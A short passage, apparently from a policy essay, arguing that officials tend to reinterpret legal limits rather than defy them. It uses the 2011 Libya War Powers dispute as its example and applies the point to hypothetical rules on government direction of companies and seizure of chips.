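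Officials are perhaps more likely to reinterpret the rule than to defy it openly. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires presidents to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress authorizes them. When American operations in Libya passed that limit in 2011, the Obama administration argued that they did not amount to "hostilities". A president could similarly argue that a daily call with three chief executives was not "direction". Whether the government had taken more than 10 percent of a company's chips would be harder to dispute.
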